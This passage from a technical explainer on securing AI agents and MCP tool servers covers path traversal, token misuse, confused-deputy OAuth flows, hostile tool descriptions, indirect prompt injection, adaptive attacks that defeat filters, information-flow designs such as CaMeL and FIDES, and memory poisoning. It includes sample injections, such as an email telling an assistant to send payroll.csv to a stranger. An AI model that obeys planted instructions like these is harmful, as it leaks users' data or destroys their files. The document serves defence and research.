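| Ana | "../payroll/june.csv" | Yes | No | Not reached |
| Ben | "old.txt" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ana | "old.txt" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The payroll path is valid text, so it passes the schema. The server then has to work out which file it refers to. Let *F* be the permitted folder and *p* the argument. Let *r* be the operation that follows every link and every "..", which means "go up one folder". The server calculates

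*q* = *r*(*F*/*p*)

and continues only if *q* is inside *r*(*F*). Here *F*/*p* is /team/drafts/../payroll/june.csv, which resolves to /team/payroll/june.csv, outside the folder.

The server must resolve the path before comparing it. The unresolved path begins with /team/drafts/, so a server that compares first would delete the payroll file. The server must also compare folder by folder, because a plain text comparison would accept "../drafts-final/plan.txt", which resolves to a path that also begins with /team/drafts.

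A stricter schema could reject any path containing two dots, but it couldn't detect a link inside the drafts folder that leads somewhere else. Another program might also insert such a link after the check. The server can prevent this by keeping the checked folder open and deleting the file relative to it.

Ben's call passes the first two checks and fails the third. His client sends an access token, a credential that states what the client may do. If Ben's token allows only reading, the server should return error 403 and name the missing permission, such as files:write. The client can then request a token with that permission. The server must still look up whether Ben may delete files in this folder. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on the token's permissions alone as a common mistake. Ana's call can also fail the third check, for example if her token has expired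 or she approved the deletion of a different file.

When a value is invalid, the server returns an error the model can read, so the model can correct a mistyped path and try again. The message should be the same whether or not the payroll file exists. Otherwise, a model influenced by an attacker could use failed deletions to find out which files exist.

### Tokens at the wrong service

An authorisation server issues a token after the user consents. The token has an expiry time, a list of scopes (the permissions it carries) and an audience, which is the service it is meant for. Given a genuine token *k*, server *s* should let user *u* perform operation *o* on object *x* at time *t* only if

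*t* < exp(*k*),  *s* ∈ aud(*k*),  need(*o*) ⊆ scope(*k*)  and  *o* ∈ *M*ₜ(*u*, *x*).

Here need(*o*) is the set of scopes operation *o* requires, and *M*ₜ is the reference monitor's rights matrix at time *t*.

Suppose Ana also uses a weather tool, and both tools accept tokens from the same authorisation server. The weather company receives her token with every request for a forecast. If the token has broad scopes and the file server doesn't check the audience, the weather company can use the token to delete Ana's drafts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires servers to reject tokens issued for another service.

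A server must not forward a client's token to a service behind it. If it did, the second service might trust the token without checking it, and its logs could show the wrong source for the request. The server has to obtain a separate token for the second service.

Giving a token fewer scopes limits the damage if it is stolen. But when a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, MCP clients are supposed to request every scope the server lists. If the server lists all its scopes, clients will therefore tend to get tokens that allow far more than the task requires.

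The July version also removed the sessions that connected one call to the next, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes. A server that needs to remember a shopping basket now returns a handle, such as a basket number, which the model sends back as an ordinary argument. Anyone who guesses another user's handle could change that user's basket, so the server must not treat the handle as proof of identity. It should store the handle with the verified user's identity and reject it from anyone else.

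Another change copies some details of each call into HTTP headers, so that a proxy can route the call without reading its body. According to SC Media, Akamai warns that a mismatch between the headers and the body can let a call bypass security controls. For example, if a proxy blocks delete_file by reading the header but the server runs the tool named in the body, a caller could put a harmless name in the header and delete_file in the body. vLLM's key check failed for a similar reason. Model Context Protocol defines an error for mismatched headers, but this protects the server only if the server compares the headers with the body.

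### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. The file server becomes one if it reaches the team's storage through a single administrator account and deletes whatever a caller names. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that MCP does not inherently give a server the identity of the user behind a request. An access token can supply that identity, but the server has to require the token and apply the user's permissions when it contacts the storage.

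A subtler version exploits the consent process itself. It affects proxy servers that connect many MCP clients to another company's service.

1. Ana connects to her storage company through the proxy, which uses the same fixed identifier for all its clients. She approves the connection, and the storage company puts a cookie in her browser that records her consent for that identifier.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address under the attacker's control for the replies.
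3. The attacker sends Ana a link that opens the storage company's sign-in page with the proxy's identifier. The page finds the cookie and skips the consent question.
4. The proxy sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can then act as Ana through the proxy.

The storage company has a record of Ana's consent, but she consented to a different client. The Model Context Protocol requires the proxy to ask her about each new client before sending her to the storage company. The proxy's consent page must name the client, list the permissions and show where the tokens will go.

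The server-side request forgery described above for vLLM also makes the server a confused deputy, because the attacker uses its access to internal machines. A hostile server can exploit an MCP client in the same way during OAuth setup, by giving it the address of a cloud metadata service instead of an authorisation server. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients block private addresses and check every redirect.

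### Hostile and changing tool descriptions

A server's owner can write directly into the model's context through tool descriptions. The owner of a hostile weather server might describe its tool as needing the contents of the user's private key file in a field called notes. If the model follows this description, it may read the file through an honest file server and send the contents to the weather server. MCP is designed to keep servers from seeing into one another, but here the model passes the data between them. The tool's schema can contain such instructions too, because its fields have their own names and descriptions.

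Two servers may also offer tools with the same name. If a hostile server offers its own delete_file, the host could send it a call meant for another server. Model Context Protocol advises hosts that combine tools from several servers to give each tool a distinct name, for example by adding a server identifier. The host should choose the identifier, because several servers can give themselves the same name.

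Annotations offer little protection against a hostile server, which could mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client can safely act on a warning from an unknown server, since the worst result is an unnecessary prompt, but it should not skip a prompt because such a server labels a tool harmless. By default, a tool without annotations is treated as able to change and destroy data, but clients vary in how strictly they apply this default.

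A server can also get approved with a harmless description and change it later. According to Schneider, the operator of a remote server can do this at any time, while a local server's description changes only when the user installs an update. Under MCP, servers that support change notifications should notify clients when their tool list changes, but the rules for tools do not require the client to ask the user for approval again.

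A client can detect such changes by storing a hash of the tool's full definition, including its schemas and annotations, when the user approves it. If a later definition has a different hash, the client disables the tool until the user has seen what changed. The hash does not cover the server's code, so a remote delete_file tool could start deleting whole folders while its description stays the same. For a local server, the user can pin the package to an exact version and run the server in a sandbox, since it would otherwise have the same privileges as the client.

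### Flaws in real MCP servers

Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* examined how MCP servers communicate with the databases and services behind them. Akamai researchers reviewed about 300 official servers with an automated AI tool and found vulnerabilities in the servers for three database products, Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS. The flaws were unsafe database input, missing authentication and data that callers could read without logging in.

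Doris's server already had a security component meant to validate every query, but attackers could still insert their own database commands (CVE-2025-66335). The Pinot flaw (CVE-2026-49257) received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Three projects are about 1% of the sample, but the share with flaws may be higher because an automated review can miss some. Official servers may also be better maintained than unofficial ones.

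The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) separates threats to MCP into traditional ones that AI makes worse and new ones. Akamai's findings are of the traditional kind, as is the server-side request forgery reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026). According to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city all fixed this flaw in their MCP servers. These cases show that the flaw recurs in unrelated organisations, but not what share of servers have it.

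A larger dispute concerns local servers, which a client starts by running a command. The firm OX Security found applications that accepted this command from users and ran it on the application's own machine. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes one such application, GPT Researcher, which ran the command even if no MCP server started. The researchers say they ran commands on six companies' live services, and their work led to ten vulnerability reports rated high or critical.

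Hackaday's *How Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol Allows For Easy Remote Execution* (2026) explains that Flowise, a program for building AI applications, tried to prevent this by permitting only certain commands and removing special characters. The researchers got past these restrictions with standard options of npx, a permitted command that can download and run packages, because Flowise didn't adequately check the command's arguments. Letting the user choose from a fixed list of complete commands would be safer.

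Anthropic, which created MCP, called the behaviour expected and said that developers are responsible for checking the input. This is reasonable for a program on Ana's own computer, where she can already run any command, but much less so for a website that accepts commands from strangers. Even then, the website's developer created the danger. OX Security replies that tens of thousands of developers cannot all be expected to find the problem themselves, which is a good argument for safer defaults in Anthropic's libraries.

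OX Security's estimates of the scale are weaker than its demonstrations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* repeats the company's figures of 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. A download count includes programs that only start a fixed local server, so it is a poor measure of how many machines a stranger could attack.

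### Enforcing rules outside the model

Even a well-written server can check only the calls that reach it. One server may allow Ana's assistant to read customer records, while an e-mail server allows it to send messages. Neither server can detect that the assistant is about to e-mail the records to a stranger.

AARM, Errico's checking layer, intercepts each action an agent attempts and compares it with a record of the user's request, earlier actions, the data the agent has read and the tools' outputs. It can then allow, deny, modify or postpone the action, or ask for further authorisation.

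- The layer always blocks some actions, such as deleting a production database.
- It blocks some normally permitted actions because of what came before, such as sending an e-mail outside the company just after reading customer data.
- It allows some normally forbidden actions because the user asked for them. For example, it may let the agent delete database records after a request to clean up test data.
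- It postpones an action when the context is unclear, such as a change of passwords outside the usual maintenance period.

The layer then writes a tamper-evident record of the action, the context, the decision and the outcome.

Errico proposes four places for the layer: a gateway for MCP traffic, the agent's software library, the operating system's kernel, or the vendor's own product. A gateway can read a tool's name and arguments, but it misses anything the agent does without MCP. For example, an agent with a command line can delete a file without calling delete_file. A kernel check can catch that deletion, but has less information about why the agent deleted the file. Coverage is difficult even in the kernel, as the gaps in Governed MCP's check show.

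A simpler rule needs no judgement about the user's intentions. Model Context Protocol discusses Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The host can record whether the session has read private data (*P*) and untrusted content (*U*), and whether the next action can send data outside (*E*). It blocks the action or asks a person if

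*P* ∧ *U* ∧ *E*.

This rule would catch the e-mail after a hostile page had entered the context. But it would interrupt many legitimate tasks and would not prevent a deletion, because deleting a file sends nothing out. The host also needs reliable information about each tool, which a hostile server's annotations cannot provide.

Errico defines such a system but does not build one, so the overhead depends on the implementation. Errico notes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls per minute. If an agent makes 300 calls in a minute, one after another, a one-millisecond check per call adds 0.3 seconds in total. A one-second check, perhaps because another model has to judge the user's intentions, adds five minutes. Ten seconds of human attention per call would add 50 minutes. An operator will want fixed rules for most calls and slower checks only for the dangerous ones.

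None of these checks protects against a faulty tool. Even if the layer correctly approves deleting old.txt, a bug in the server's code could delete the whole folder. The server's own account needs narrow permissions to limit that damage.

People who approve actions can also make mistakes. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or made the prompt show a different action from the one that ran. Reviewers who see too many prompts may start approving them without reading them. The client should build each prompt from the exact arguments it will send, not from the model's summary, and the approval should cover only those arguments. For delete_file, the prompt should show the resolved path.

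The developer can also make a wrong approval less harmful by changing the tool. If delete_file moves files to a folder that the agent cannot empty and keeps them there for 30 days, Ana can recover a draft she mistakenly let the agent delete.

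## Keeping retrieved data from acting as instructions

The checks on a tool call cover what the model proposes but not the source of the proposal. If an email in Ana's inbox contains an instruction to send a file to a stranger and her assistant follows it, the resulting call can have valid arguments and a valid token. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because the model reads the email in the same context as Ana's request.

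### Why input validation doesn't carry over to prompts

Databases have a similar problem with a reliable solution. Suppose a program looks up notes by pasting a name into a query:

SELECT * FROM notes WHERE owner = 'Ana'

A caller who gives the name as `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is true for every row, so the database returns everybody's notes. The solution is to send the query with a question mark in place of the name and send the name separately. The database then works out the structure of the command before it handles the name, so no name can add a condition. This works because the query language's grammar determines which characters are commands and which are values.

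A prompt has no grammar that separates instructions from data. A developer can put markers around an email and tell the model that everything between them is data, but the markers and the explanation are more text for the model to interpret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes how developers once added "browsing: disable" to their prompts and attackers responded with "browsing: enable". A list of forbidden phrases doesn't help much either. One injection that got past a detector looked like an office memo and claimed that company policy required deleting a certain file whenever somebody rescheduled a meeting.

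Some legitimate requests also require the model to act on what it reads. If Ana says "do the tasks on my to-do list", she wants the model to treat the list as instructions. Whether a sentence is an instruction therefore depends on what the user wanted, which no parser can determine from the sentence alone.

Zhou and colleagues treat prompt injection as inherent to the interface, and current models have no mechanism that enforces the boundary between instructions and data. A developer can make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, or limit what happens when it does.

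### Filters and training against an attacker who adapts

Most defences try to make the model less likely to follow injected instructions. Some change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others train the model on examples of injections so it learns to ignore them, or use a separate model to detect and block injections. Developers often test these defences on a fixed set of old attacks, and many defences then appear almost perfect.

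Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against attackers who adapt, including the eight in the table below, which are aimed mainly at prompt injection. Their automated attack proposes several injections, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best to write the next batch. One version uses a language model to write the new injections, and another also trains that model on the scores. The researchers put no tight limit on computing time because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take.

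| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to take instructions from one part of the prompt only | Every case tested |
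| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate model | Over 90% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the two prompting defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Another detector, PIGuard, held out somewhat better than the others against the researchers' attack, which succeeded 71% of the time. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences and gave the attack on the detectors each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker may not see. But human attackers also broke the defences with less feedback. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in an online contest together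 succeeded in all of them.

A larger contest measured how well the models themselves resist injected instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The company Gray Swan ran the contest with AI developers and government institutes in the UK and the US. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the model do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. For example, an attacker's email might make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary.

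All 13 models failed at least sometimes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures look much better than those of Nasr and colleagues partly because they count something different. They give the share of individual attempts that worked, including each participant's early failures, whereas an automated search counts as successful if it eventually finds one injection that works. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance each time would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 tries:

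1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Real attempts are not independent, but successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. Some attack templates also worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, so an attacker can reuse a good one. But participants had more help than attackers usually have, because they could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which tool call to target. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

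The models in that contest date from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, and has started a public bug bounty for injections against agents in commercial use. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models without any added defence. Injections succeeded in 1.5% of 949 cases against Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. The attacks were a fixed set from a benchmark, and the researchers warn against reading the zero as general robustness.

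AI developers mainly reply that imperfect defences still reduce harm when an application combines several. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept a modest version of this and call detectors "useful—but limited", because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. That is a good reason to use one, since most people who plant instructions on web pages will not run an optimisation program against a particular product. A model that resists 99.5% of attempts also forces an attacker to make many of them, which somebody may notice.

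The argument is weaker against a determined attacker, who can buy the same product and practise in private until an injection works. Nasr and colleagues still got injections past several detectors combined, so the layers do not fail independently. A well-trained model and a detector may make an assistant safe enough if it can only summarise public web pages, but an assistant that can send payroll files also needs a limit that holds when both fail.

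### Separating the planner from the reader

Such a limit has to be in ordinary software around the model. Willison's Dual LLM pattern, proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and chooses the tools, but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to the reader, which has no tools. An injection in an email reaches only the reader, which can at worst return a bad answer.

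CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) implements this pattern. The planner writes a short Python program from the user's request and the tool descriptions. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps a record, called a capability, of where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' capabilities against a security policy.

The program fixes in advance which tool calls are possible. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch. The policy is still necessary because untrusted data can change the arguments of a planned call. If the program takes a recipient's address from an email, an attacker can supply a different address without altering the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an altered recipient or file name, which CaMeL's capability check is meant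 to catch.

FIDES, a Microsoft design that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, lets the planner choose one step at a time. It therefore copes better with tasks in which the next step depends on what the last one found. FIDES gives every piece of data a label with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part is the set of people allowed to read the data. When the system combines data labelled (*i*₁, *R*₁) with data labelled (*i*₂, *R*₂), the result is untrusted if either input was, and its permitted readers are

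*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂.

Anything a model writes gets the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can tell which parts of the context influenced the output. For example, if the context contains one document that Ana and Ben may read and another that only Ana may read, only Ana may read the output.

### From a malicious email to a refused call

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise today's emails and send the summary to Ben. One of the emails is from Eve, a stranger, and tells the assistant to send her the file payroll.csv. The tool that sends email has a policy, of a kind that Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use for tools that send data out. It allows a call only if at least one of these conditions holds:

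- the decision to send and the choice of recipient come from trusted data alone, or
- every recipient is among the permitted readers of what the call sends.

Consider first a simple agent that tracks labels but shows the planner everything. The label of the context changes as follows.

| Event | Label of the new data | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
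| The assistant reads Eve's email | Untrusted, Ana and Eve may read | Untrusted, Ana and Eve may read |
| The model follows Eve's instruction and opens payroll.csv | Trusted, Ana and Ben may read | Untrusted, only Ana may read |
| The model proposes to send the file to Eve | Untrusted, only Ana may read | The software refuses the call |

The software lets the model open the file because reading it has no outside effect. The call to send the file fails the first condition because Eve's email was in the context when the model proposed the call. It fails the second because Eve is not in the set {Ana}. Rewording the email would not change either result, because the labels depend on where the text came from, not on what it says.

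Unfortunately, the same labels would block the summary that Ana asked for. Once Eve's email is in the context, any call to send something is untrusted, and Ben is not among the permitted readers of Eve's email. FIDES solves this by hiding the untrusted text from the planner:

1. The assistant fetches the emails. FIDES stores Eve's text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the context remains trusted.
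2. The planner asks the reader to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable, which it labels untrusted.
3. The planner proposes a call that sends the second variable to Ben, whose address came from Ana's request.
4. FIDES checks the policy. The decision and the address are both trusted, so the call passes the first condition. FIDES then replaces the variable's name with the summary and sends the email.

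The planner never reads Eve's instruction and has no reason to propose sending the payroll file. The labels protect against Eve, but they don't protect against the model's own errors. If the planner mistakenly proposed sending the file, the call could pass because the context is trusted.

Sometimes the planner has to know what a variable contains. For example, Ana might ask the assistant to create a calendar entry if any of the emails requests a meeting. The planner can open the variable, but the context then becomes untrusted and later calls may fail. FIDES also lets the planner ask the reader a yes-or-no question. A policy can accept the answer even from an untrusted source, because Eve can change the answer but cannot put an instruction in it.

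### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Researchers usually compare these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated offices, bank accounts, chat channels and travel services. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the set with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, and describes its attacks as relatively simple.

In tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent. With policies enabled, none succeeded against FIDES or against the basic agent with labels. Without policies, 21 still succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could open a hostile variable and follow the instructions in it. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successful but the researchers judged harmless or permitted by policy after checking them by hand.

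The result of zero is partly due to how the data was labelled. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. An operator has to label data without knowing which attacks will come. However, the weakness of the benchmark's attacks matters less here than it does for filters, because wording an attack better does not change the data's label. The main question for a new deployment is whether its labels and policies are right.

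At first, securing agents greatly reduced how many tasks they completed. Across the four AgentDojo environments, an unrestricted basic agent completed an average of about 84% of tasks. Under the same policies, FIDES completed about 50% and a basic agent about 42%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for designs of this type at up to 30%.

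Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair, because commercial agents without such a design often ask a person to approve each important action. Their successor to FIDES, PRUDENTIA, gives the planner the policies and labels so that it can take them into account. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains ten legitimate tasks, Ana can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. The table shows their results on AgentDojo with GPT-5.

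| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks about every important action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels and policies | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA completed as many tasks alone as the basic agent did with a person approving its actions. This is strong evidence that better models and planning can prevent most of the loss in completed tasks, at least on this benchmark. It is not separate evidence of security, because the researchers assumed that a person would reject every malicious request. PRUDENTIA also uses far more text. With GPT-4o, a task cost about 4 to 6 cents, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels, although the researchers had not tried to reduce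 PRUDENTIA's cost.

PRUDENTIA was tested against attacks on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses copies of Reddit and GitLab. Injections diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, and never diverted PRUDENTIA. But WASP's only user tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the planner to read untrusted text.

AgentDojo also has flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has replaced the bill's text. No agent could complete this task, so failing it provides no information about the defence.

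### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, but in many applications one agent now gives tasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

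The database agent and the coordinating agent correctly treated the text as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and added the outside email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, at least one user request allows it in any system with two or more such agents and a source of untrusted data.

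Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving planner sees the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output. The data is passed separately in variables that the planner cannot read. The researchers tested this with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

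On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The researchers switched off CaMeL's policies in all these tests, so the results measure only the effect of protecting the plan.

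### Harm that stays within the rules

False content gets through all of these designs. Eve can write an email that instructs the reader to leave another message out of the summary or to report that a project has been cancelled, and Ben will receive the false summary from Ana's account. A policy could require the text to be trusted too, but then the assistant could not send summaries of strangers' emails. Showing Ben which emails the summary came from is more practical.

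An attacker can also choose among the actions that the plan allows. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to pay an invoice if the supplier confirms delivery and otherwise to cancel the order. The plan contains both actions, so a false confirmation can trigger the payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation of the plan. FIDES's yes-or-no answers have the same weakness, since one bit can determine whether a payment is made. The condition for a dangerous branch should therefore come from a source that the attacker can't write to, or from the user.

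An agent's choice of actions can also leak secrets. If an agent sends a public message only when a confidential file contains a certain word, anyone who sees the message and knows the rule can infer that the file contains the word. FIDES does not track such leaks. Costa and colleagues considered requiring noninterference, which means that secrets have no effect on what outsiders can observe, but that rule would essentially forbid an agent to do anything publicly visible after reading something confidential.

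Finally, the software enforces whatever policy it is given, even a mistaken one. In the WASP tests, Kolluri and colleagues let the agent scroll and hover over items in any context because they assumed attackers could not exploit this on Reddit or GitLab. That assumption would be wrong on a site where hovering triggers an action. Labels can also be wrong. If an operator labels every email from inside the company trusted, an attacker with one stolen staff account can instruct everybody's assistant. The designs also trust the user, the tools and the tool descriptions, so they do not stop a hostile tool server that plants instructions in a description. And if Ana endorses an email without noticing the instruction Eve injected, the software will treat that instruction as Ana's.

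### Document stores and memory

Text in a document store or an agent's memory can enter the context repeatedly for months, whereas a web page enters it once. Many companies let an assistant search a store of their internal documents. The store turns each passage and question into an embedding and returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

Such a store needs access control of its own, because similarity has nothing to do with permission. For a user *u*, the search should consider only the documents

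*C*(*u*) = {*d* : *u* ∈ readers(*d*)}

and return the best matches among them. Filtering after the search is worse than filtering before it. If the store finds the five best matches and then removes three that Ben may not see, the gap tells him that secret documents on the subject exist. The store should check current permissions at each search, because a copy of last year's permissions would let Ben keep reading a folder after he has lost access.

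Poisoning is the opposite problem, in which an attacker writes something into the store for others to retrieve. The attacker doesn't have to control much of the store. If the assistant reads the five best matches, one passage that closely resembles a likely question may be enough. The passage can contain an injection or just a false fact, such as a new bank account number for a supplier. A detector for planted instructions would miss the false fact because it contains no instructions.

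Labels can help if they record who could have written each document. Costa and colleagues describe an integrity label of this kind, and when the system combines two documents, the result's possible writers are everyone on either list. A payment tool could then accept an account number *a* only if

writers(*a*) ⊆ *F*,

where *F* is the finance team. A number from a wiki that all staff can edit would fail this test. The assistant might still display the false number to an employee, who could then make the payment by hand.

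An agent writes its own memory, so an injection can get the agent to poison it. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) cites research by Yang and colleagues in which injected text in an agent's long-term memory persisted across sessions and later triggered unauthorised tool calls. By then the hostile page that contained the injection is no longer in the context, and the instruction looks like something the agent learned from its user.

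Negi and Beshane propose a gate that checks each item before the agent stores it. If a shared screen shows a support ticket number and a password, the gate might keep the number and reject the password. Their prototype does not keep memory between sessions, so it provides no evidence that the gate stops persistent injections. The gate also relies on recognising bad content, the approach that failed in the adaptive tests.

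Keeping the label with the memory is more reliable. In FIDES's model, anything a tool writes gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool reads, so a memory based on Eve's email would still be labelled untrusted next month. This works only if the memory store saves the label. If it saves only the text, nothing in the next session distinguishes Eve's words from Ana's, and untrusted text can pass as trusted, as it did between the three agents. The store should also record the source of each memory, so that an operator who discovers a hostile page can delete everything that came from it.

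Labelled memory creates a practical problem for the many agents that load their memories at the start of every session. A single untrusted memory would make the whole context untrusted before the user had typed anything. The agent would have to keep untrusted memories in variables until it needed them, or ask Ana to endorse the ones worth keeping.

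## Fuzzing the interfaces

The software that keeps Eve's email away from the planner consists of ordinary programs, as do the file loaders, inference servers and tool servers described earlier. Each protects its boundary only if it works as its developers intended. Fuzzing tests this by running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller (2025) report in *Language-Based Protocol Testing* that Google's OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source software, has helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects.

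### The coverage-guided loop

Most programs reject random data at their first check, so a fuzzer that sends only random inputs rarely tests the code beyond it. A coverage-guided fuzzer measures how far into the program each input gets and creates new inputs from those that get furthest.

1. When developers compile the program, they add small instructions that record which branches of the code run.
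2. They give the fuzzer a few valid inputs, called seeds.
3. The fuzzer picks a seed and changes it, for example by flipping bits or by copying part of another seed.
4. It runs the program on the result. An oracle, the rule that decides whether a behaviour is a failure, checks what happened.
5. If the program failed, the fuzzer saves the input for the developers. If the input reached a new branch, it becomes a seed. The fuzzer discards the rest and goes back to step 3.

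Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes, and checks the bytes one at a time. Guessing all four together takes up to 256⁴ attempts, or about 4.3 billion. With coverage feedback, the fuzzer detects that a correct first byte reaches a new branch, so it keeps that input and works on the second byte. Finding all four bytes this way takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses at the right positions. *Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (2024) calls this greybox fuzzing, because the fuzzer gets some information about what happens inside the program, and describes it as the most widely used kind of fuzzing.

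The simplest oracle is a crash. Developers often add AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, because such an error might otherwise have no visible effect during the test.

### Fitting the input to the target

Each input to a model-file loader is one file, but changing its bytes at random works badly. An extra character in a safetensors header makes the header longer than its stated length, and the loader will usually reject the file before it reads any tensor. A better fuzzer changes the list of tensors, then recalculates the lengths and positions so that the rest of the file stays valid. It should sometimes leave a length or position wrong, as an attacker would.

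A loader can also fail without crashing. OSV's *CVE-2026-53923* describes vLLM code that truncated 64-bit tensor sizes to a smaller integer type when handling GGUF files. If that type holds 32 bits, a size of 5 billion becomes about 705 million. The code would then fill only 14% of the output, and the rest would contain whatever was already in the GPU's memory, possibly another customer's data. A fuzzer could catch this by filling the memory with a known pattern beforehand and checking the output for that pattern.

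A tool server's answer can depend on earlier messages, so a fuzzer has to send it whole conversations. *APFuzz* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The fuzzer picks a server state to explore and a recorded conversation that leads there. It replays the first part unchanged, alters the middle and sends the rest. It keeps the new conversation if the server ran new code or entered a new state. This is slow because the fuzzer normally restarts the server each time.

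Random changes also tend to break a conversation early. Liggesmeyer and colleagues instead write a grammar that lists the possible messages and which side sends each one. They add constraints that link messages, such as a rule that an email server's greeting must repeat the name the client gave. The fuzzer uses these constraints both to produce valid messages and to check the replies. The researchers tested protocols such as email and file transfer rather than MCP, but the method would suit MCP, where either side may be hostile, because the fuzzer can play a hostile client or a hostile server with the same grammar.

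For the shopping-basket handles in the July version of MCP, the constraint would be that only the user who created a basket can change it. The fuzzer could create a basket as Ana, then try to change it by sending her handle with Ben's token. The server fails the test if it accepts the request. It may have run the same code as for a normal purchase, so neither code coverage nor a crash would reveal the mistake.

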